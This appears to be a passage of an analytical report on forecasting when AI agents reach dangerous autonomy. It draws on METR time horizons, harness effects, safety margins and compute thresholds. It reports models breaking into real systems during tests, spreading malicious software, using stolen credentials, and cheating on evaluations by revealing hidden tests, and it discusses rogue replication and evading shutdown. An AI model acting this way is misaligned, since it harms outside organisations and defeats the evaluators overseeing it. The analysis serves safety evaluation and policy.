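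Steady progress can also have a sudden effect. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this part of Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI system whose IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper. When it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of progress was the same in both years. Mathematics in 2026 was a little like this, because a conjecture is either proved or unproved. A model that gets steadily better at proofs will seem to achieve nothing on a famous problem until it solves it.

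Christiano's main prediction was that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within four years before it first doubled within one. That would give governments years of obvious warning. Yudkowsky replied that AI might have little visible effect on the economy beforehand, because regulation can keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market for years and a deceptive AI system might hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

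Forecasters could not use even a perfectly smooth curve to predict when a particular ability will appear. When OpenAI published its loss record, Yudkowsky (quoted by Mowshowitz) commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which level of loss. Pachocki's curve can show that the next model will predict code better, but researchers still have to test whether the model can copy itself to another computer.

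## What each view implies for when dangerous autonomy appears

Nobody can measure dangerous autonomy directly, so forecasters usually extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when it will reach a worrying level. This method suits the general-training view best, but putting numbers on the other two views also makes their assumptions easier to see.

### Extending the trend

METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave the best models of the day a horizon of around 110 minutes. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). If that continues, the time until the horizon reaches H hours is

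months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. Growth by that factor takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, which gives a date in early September 2027. The month is only a convenient milestone, and nobody has shown that agents become dangerous at that point.

The starting point is less certain than the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, which would move the forecast by about a month. But if METR's human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A time horizon of one working month would then be anywhere from 5 to 14 months away. These errors could be larger for the new tasks,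 because most of their human times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The rate could also change. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. If the doubling time went back to seven months, METR's original estimate, a time horizon of one working month would be 18 months away instead of 9.5.

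Other forecasters expect the pace to increase because AI systems now do part of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think AI systems will probably replace human AI researchers entirely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

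Faster research would bring distant milestones forward by more than near ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the working-month milestone comes after 8.7 months, less than a month earlier than with a constant doubling time. The working-year milestone (2,000 hours) comes after 17 months instead of 22.

### Adding a better harness or a missing idea

On the integration view, a new harness could bring the date forward. A harness that doubles the time horizon saves one doubling time, or 3.6 months, so agents would reach a horizon of one working month after about 5.9 months, in the middle of May 2027. In general, a harness that multiplies the horizon by k saves 3.6 × log₂(k) months, so a tenfold gain saves about a year. The same harness would save more time if training were improving models more slowly. For example, doubling the horizon would save seven months if the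 doubling time were seven months.

There are two reasons to be careful with this adjustment. First, METR has looked for gains from commercial harnesses and found no significant ones. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the model's preliminary result was below one hour in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. Second, harnesses improved during the years the trend covers, so the 3.6-month figure already includes part of their contribution.

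The breakthrough view offers no trend to extrapolate, so any forecast based on it is a guess. If a missing idea has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. If five years pass without the idea, the median further wait is still 6.6 years, because the model keeps the yearly chance at 10%. AI systems could shorten the wait by helping with the search. If they doubled its speed, the yearly chance would rise to 19% and the median wait would fall to 3.3 years.

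Someone who is unsure which view is right can combine them. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the trend and 30% to the missing idea. The trend reaches a working month within the year, so the chance of that happening is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, or 73%

| Time from November 2026 | Idea is missing | 70/30 mix | 70/30 mix, with a harness that doubles the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 2% | 72% |
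| 1 year | 10% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 years | 19% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 years | 41% | 82% | 82% |

The harness does not change the one-year forecast, but it raises the six-month forecast from 2% to 72%. Real forecasts should be less sensitive than this, because the jump comes from treating the trend as exact, which puts the milestone on a known day.

The calculation makes three other strong assumptions: that METR's 27-hour figure is accurate, that a new idea works as soon as someone has it, and that without the idea agents never reach a working month. The last is hard to believe when agents are fewer than three doublings away. A better argument for the breakthrough view is that agents may well reach a working month on software tasks and still lack what they need to act alone in the world. The 70/30 split is also an opinion. Moving ten points of weight from the trend to the missing idea lowers the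 one-year forecast by nine points, so an even split gives 55%.

A more reasonable forecast allows that the trend may fail. If the trend has an 80% chance of reaching a working month within the year, the combined forecast falls to 59%. If the year passed without the milestone, the forecaster's belief that an idea is missing should rise from 30% to about 66%.

### Why a 50% horizon is not a danger threshold

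A 167-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks and doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for a month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear goals and need little background knowledge, so the agent is being compared with a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

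Whether an agent with a 50% success rate completes a task also depends largely on the particular task, not just on chance. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may therefore be completely reliable at one dangerous task and consistently fail at another of the same length.

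Harmful projects differ in how much reliability they need. An agent trying to break into a system may be able to fail many times with little consequence. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time. But a single mistake may expose an agent that has to hide from fraud investigators for months. A 50% horizon can therefore understate the danger from break-ins and overstate the danger from long-running fraud.

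The dates are much later for work that requires reliability. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected time horizons at 80% success to be about a quarter as long as those at 50%. Closing that gap would take two more doublings, so an agent would reach a horizon of one working month at 80% success after about 17 months.

Ordinary work is even harder for AI models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed 33-fold, closing it would take another 18 months, for a total of nearly three years. Naam thinks the gap is growing, so the wait would be longer. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been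 impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Tests of judgment support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

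METR has made the most explicit attempt to connect time horizons with danger. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered two routes to catastrophe. In one, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as productive. In the other, called *rogue replication*, an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run without people, and avoids being shut down.

METR projected the horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, to April 2026. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had stronger models internally, and took a value near the top of the resulting projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most such methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged even 20 hours too short for either route. One reason was that agents do worse in messy settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems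 had made catastrophic errors when trying to keep a vending machine stocked.

A year later, public models have passed a time horizon of 20 hours, though on a different set of tasks. That doesn't mean they can replicate on their own, because METR gave 20 hours as a level it considered safe, not as the point where danger begins. But evaluators can no longer cite a horizon below 20 hours as a reason for confidence, and now have to rely on other limitations, such as unreliability or poor judgment, which are harder to measure.

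### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Some parts of dangerous autonomy have already appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In each run, a single instance of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

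Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. During the incident, it failed to register an account and kept looking until it found another way. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised the company was real but assumed the attack was part of the task. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

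These runs match much of the definition of dangerous autonomy. But the models were trying to complete the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The configuration mistake doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one, reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a third, larger example.

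A single date for dangerous autonomy is misleading. Agents can already break into some real systems, but they may learn at quite different times to stay hidden, pay for their own computers and recover from a shutdown.

The danger from an autonomous model depends on its willingness to do harm as well as its ability. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were willing about 30% of the time. The danger from willingness can evidently fall while models become more capable, and time horizons would not show the decline. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

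Anthropic also did not find the earliest incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. Its first search, which it described in July, covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of other runs that also had internet access. After finding the January incident, the company scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. At the current rate, time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months, so evidence found that late may come from agents much weaker than the current ones.

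### What testers could see in advance

If integration is the main thing missing, testers should be able to see the separate abilities before any agent can combine them. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time when testers set it up separately. In the full project, the agent must also carry the plan across the four handovers between steps, and it loses track at 40% of them. It therefore completes the project only 8% of the time (0.9^5 × 0.6^4). Someone then builds a better *orchestrator*, the component that chooses the next step and passes on the results, and the agent loses track at only 2% of handovers. Its success rate on each step is still 90%, but it now completes the project 54% of the time.

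Testers could have predicted this by multiplying the success rates of the five steps. The result, 0.9^5 or 59%, is what the agent would score if it never lost track. If its actual score is far below that, a better orchestrator could raise it substantially. The method works only if the testers have chosen the right steps.

The jump could also come from almost anyone, because people can build a harness around a downloaded model without telling its developer. Besides watching a few large companies, evaluators would have to follow new public harnesses and test them on models that are already available.

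Tests would give much less warning of a breakthrough, because today's models would not have the new ability in any form. The signs would appear inside one company, for example in a small experiment that improves unusually fast as researchers enlarge it, and outsiders would depend on the company to tell them. METR said that its forecast for OpenAI could not rule out a break in the trend caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. The forecast relied partly on OpenAI's assurance, which METR did not verify, that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities were in line with the computing power behind it.

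Companies have a commercial reason to hide breakthroughs. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A breakthrough big enough to cause danger would also help competitors, so one developer could be well ahead before anyone else knew.

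If capable agents come from general training, dangerous autonomy is easiest to foresee, as long as the trend in capability holds. Cyber tests show how quickly such a trend can change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. A tenfold increase would take 27 months at the November rate and 16 months at the February rate.

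Individual forecasters have had the same experience. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for the year. Within weeks, she thought her software engineering predictions were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Some changes in slope may have an identifiable cause, such as when developers began training reasoning models. But forecasters usually need several new models to distinguish a steeper trend from one unusually good result, and AISI could not yet tell which it was seeing.

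Tests can also run out of difficult tasks just as the forecast becomes important. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its later, harder tasks partly solved this problem, but they will also become too easy if horizons keep growing tenfold a year.

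Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting successful cheating as success raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. For example, it found ways to reveal hidden tests. An evaluator has to score such a run as a failure at the task, but the run may also be evidence of an ability that matters for safety.

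### How large a safety margin should be

*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities through prompts, tools, harness design or light training. Because evaluators have only a few weeks for this and users have as long as the model is available, companies' safety frameworks need a margin between the test result that triggers stronger precautions and the capability level the companies consider dangerous.

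The trend gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a company treats a working month as its limit and tests its newest model every six months. Between tests, its models' horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If a better harness could double the horizon as well, the total factor is 6.3, so the company should act when a test shows

167 / 6.3 ≈ 26 hours

Public models have already passed that point. With tests every three months, the figure would be 47 hours. A company that wants to wait longer before acting can therefore test more often, if it can run and interpret the tests quickly. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

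Some companies have put similar margins into their policies. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy called for a full new assessment when a model had the equivalent of four times the training compute of the last model assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A fixed number of months protects less as progress speeds up. When horizons doubled every seven months, they grew about 1.8-fold in six months, and now they grow 3.2-fold in the same period.

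A company can also base a threshold on what AI does in practice instead of on a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic crosses it when the company's progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's research work is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Such a threshold avoids the problem of tests that are too easy, but it triggers only after the effect has begun. Outsiders also can't check whether it has been crossed without the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report.

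### Retesting models that have already passed

A test result describes one version of a model in one harness with one budget. After testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a later *checkpoint*, a copy saved further along in development, and ran it on two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model attacks from inside. The later checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates, even without a new release.

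Testers can miss an ability if they make too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, and a tester who stopped there would record that it could not do the task. The model would fail ten attempts in a row less than 3% of the time.

Measured capability also depends on the token budget. AISI limits its cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models over the years. It says this setup understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models. A result that looks safe at 2.5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the same model.

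On the integration view, developers should retest a released model whenever a much better harness appears, the model gets new tools, or running it for longer becomes much cheaper. If a new test shows a dangerous ability, a company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the weights. Before releasing an open model, developers therefore have to leave enough safety margin to cover future harnesses and fine-tuning.

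### What training compute leaves out

Governments have often used training compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations and counts compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

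This works reasonably well if dangerous abilities come mainly from general training, since the most capable models then tend to be the ones trained with the most compute. But more efficient training gradually moves models below the line, and a breakthrough could do so all at once. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, close to Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms, an equally good model will need about 6 × 10^25 in two years. If it improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, an equally good model will need about 6 × 10^24, which is below both lines.

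Integration does not count towards training-compute thresholds. A model's training compute stays the same when developers give it a new harness, run it for 100 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, or let hundreds of copies exchange messages. Regulators could still use training compute to decide which models to test before release, but they would need other triggers for changes made afterwards.
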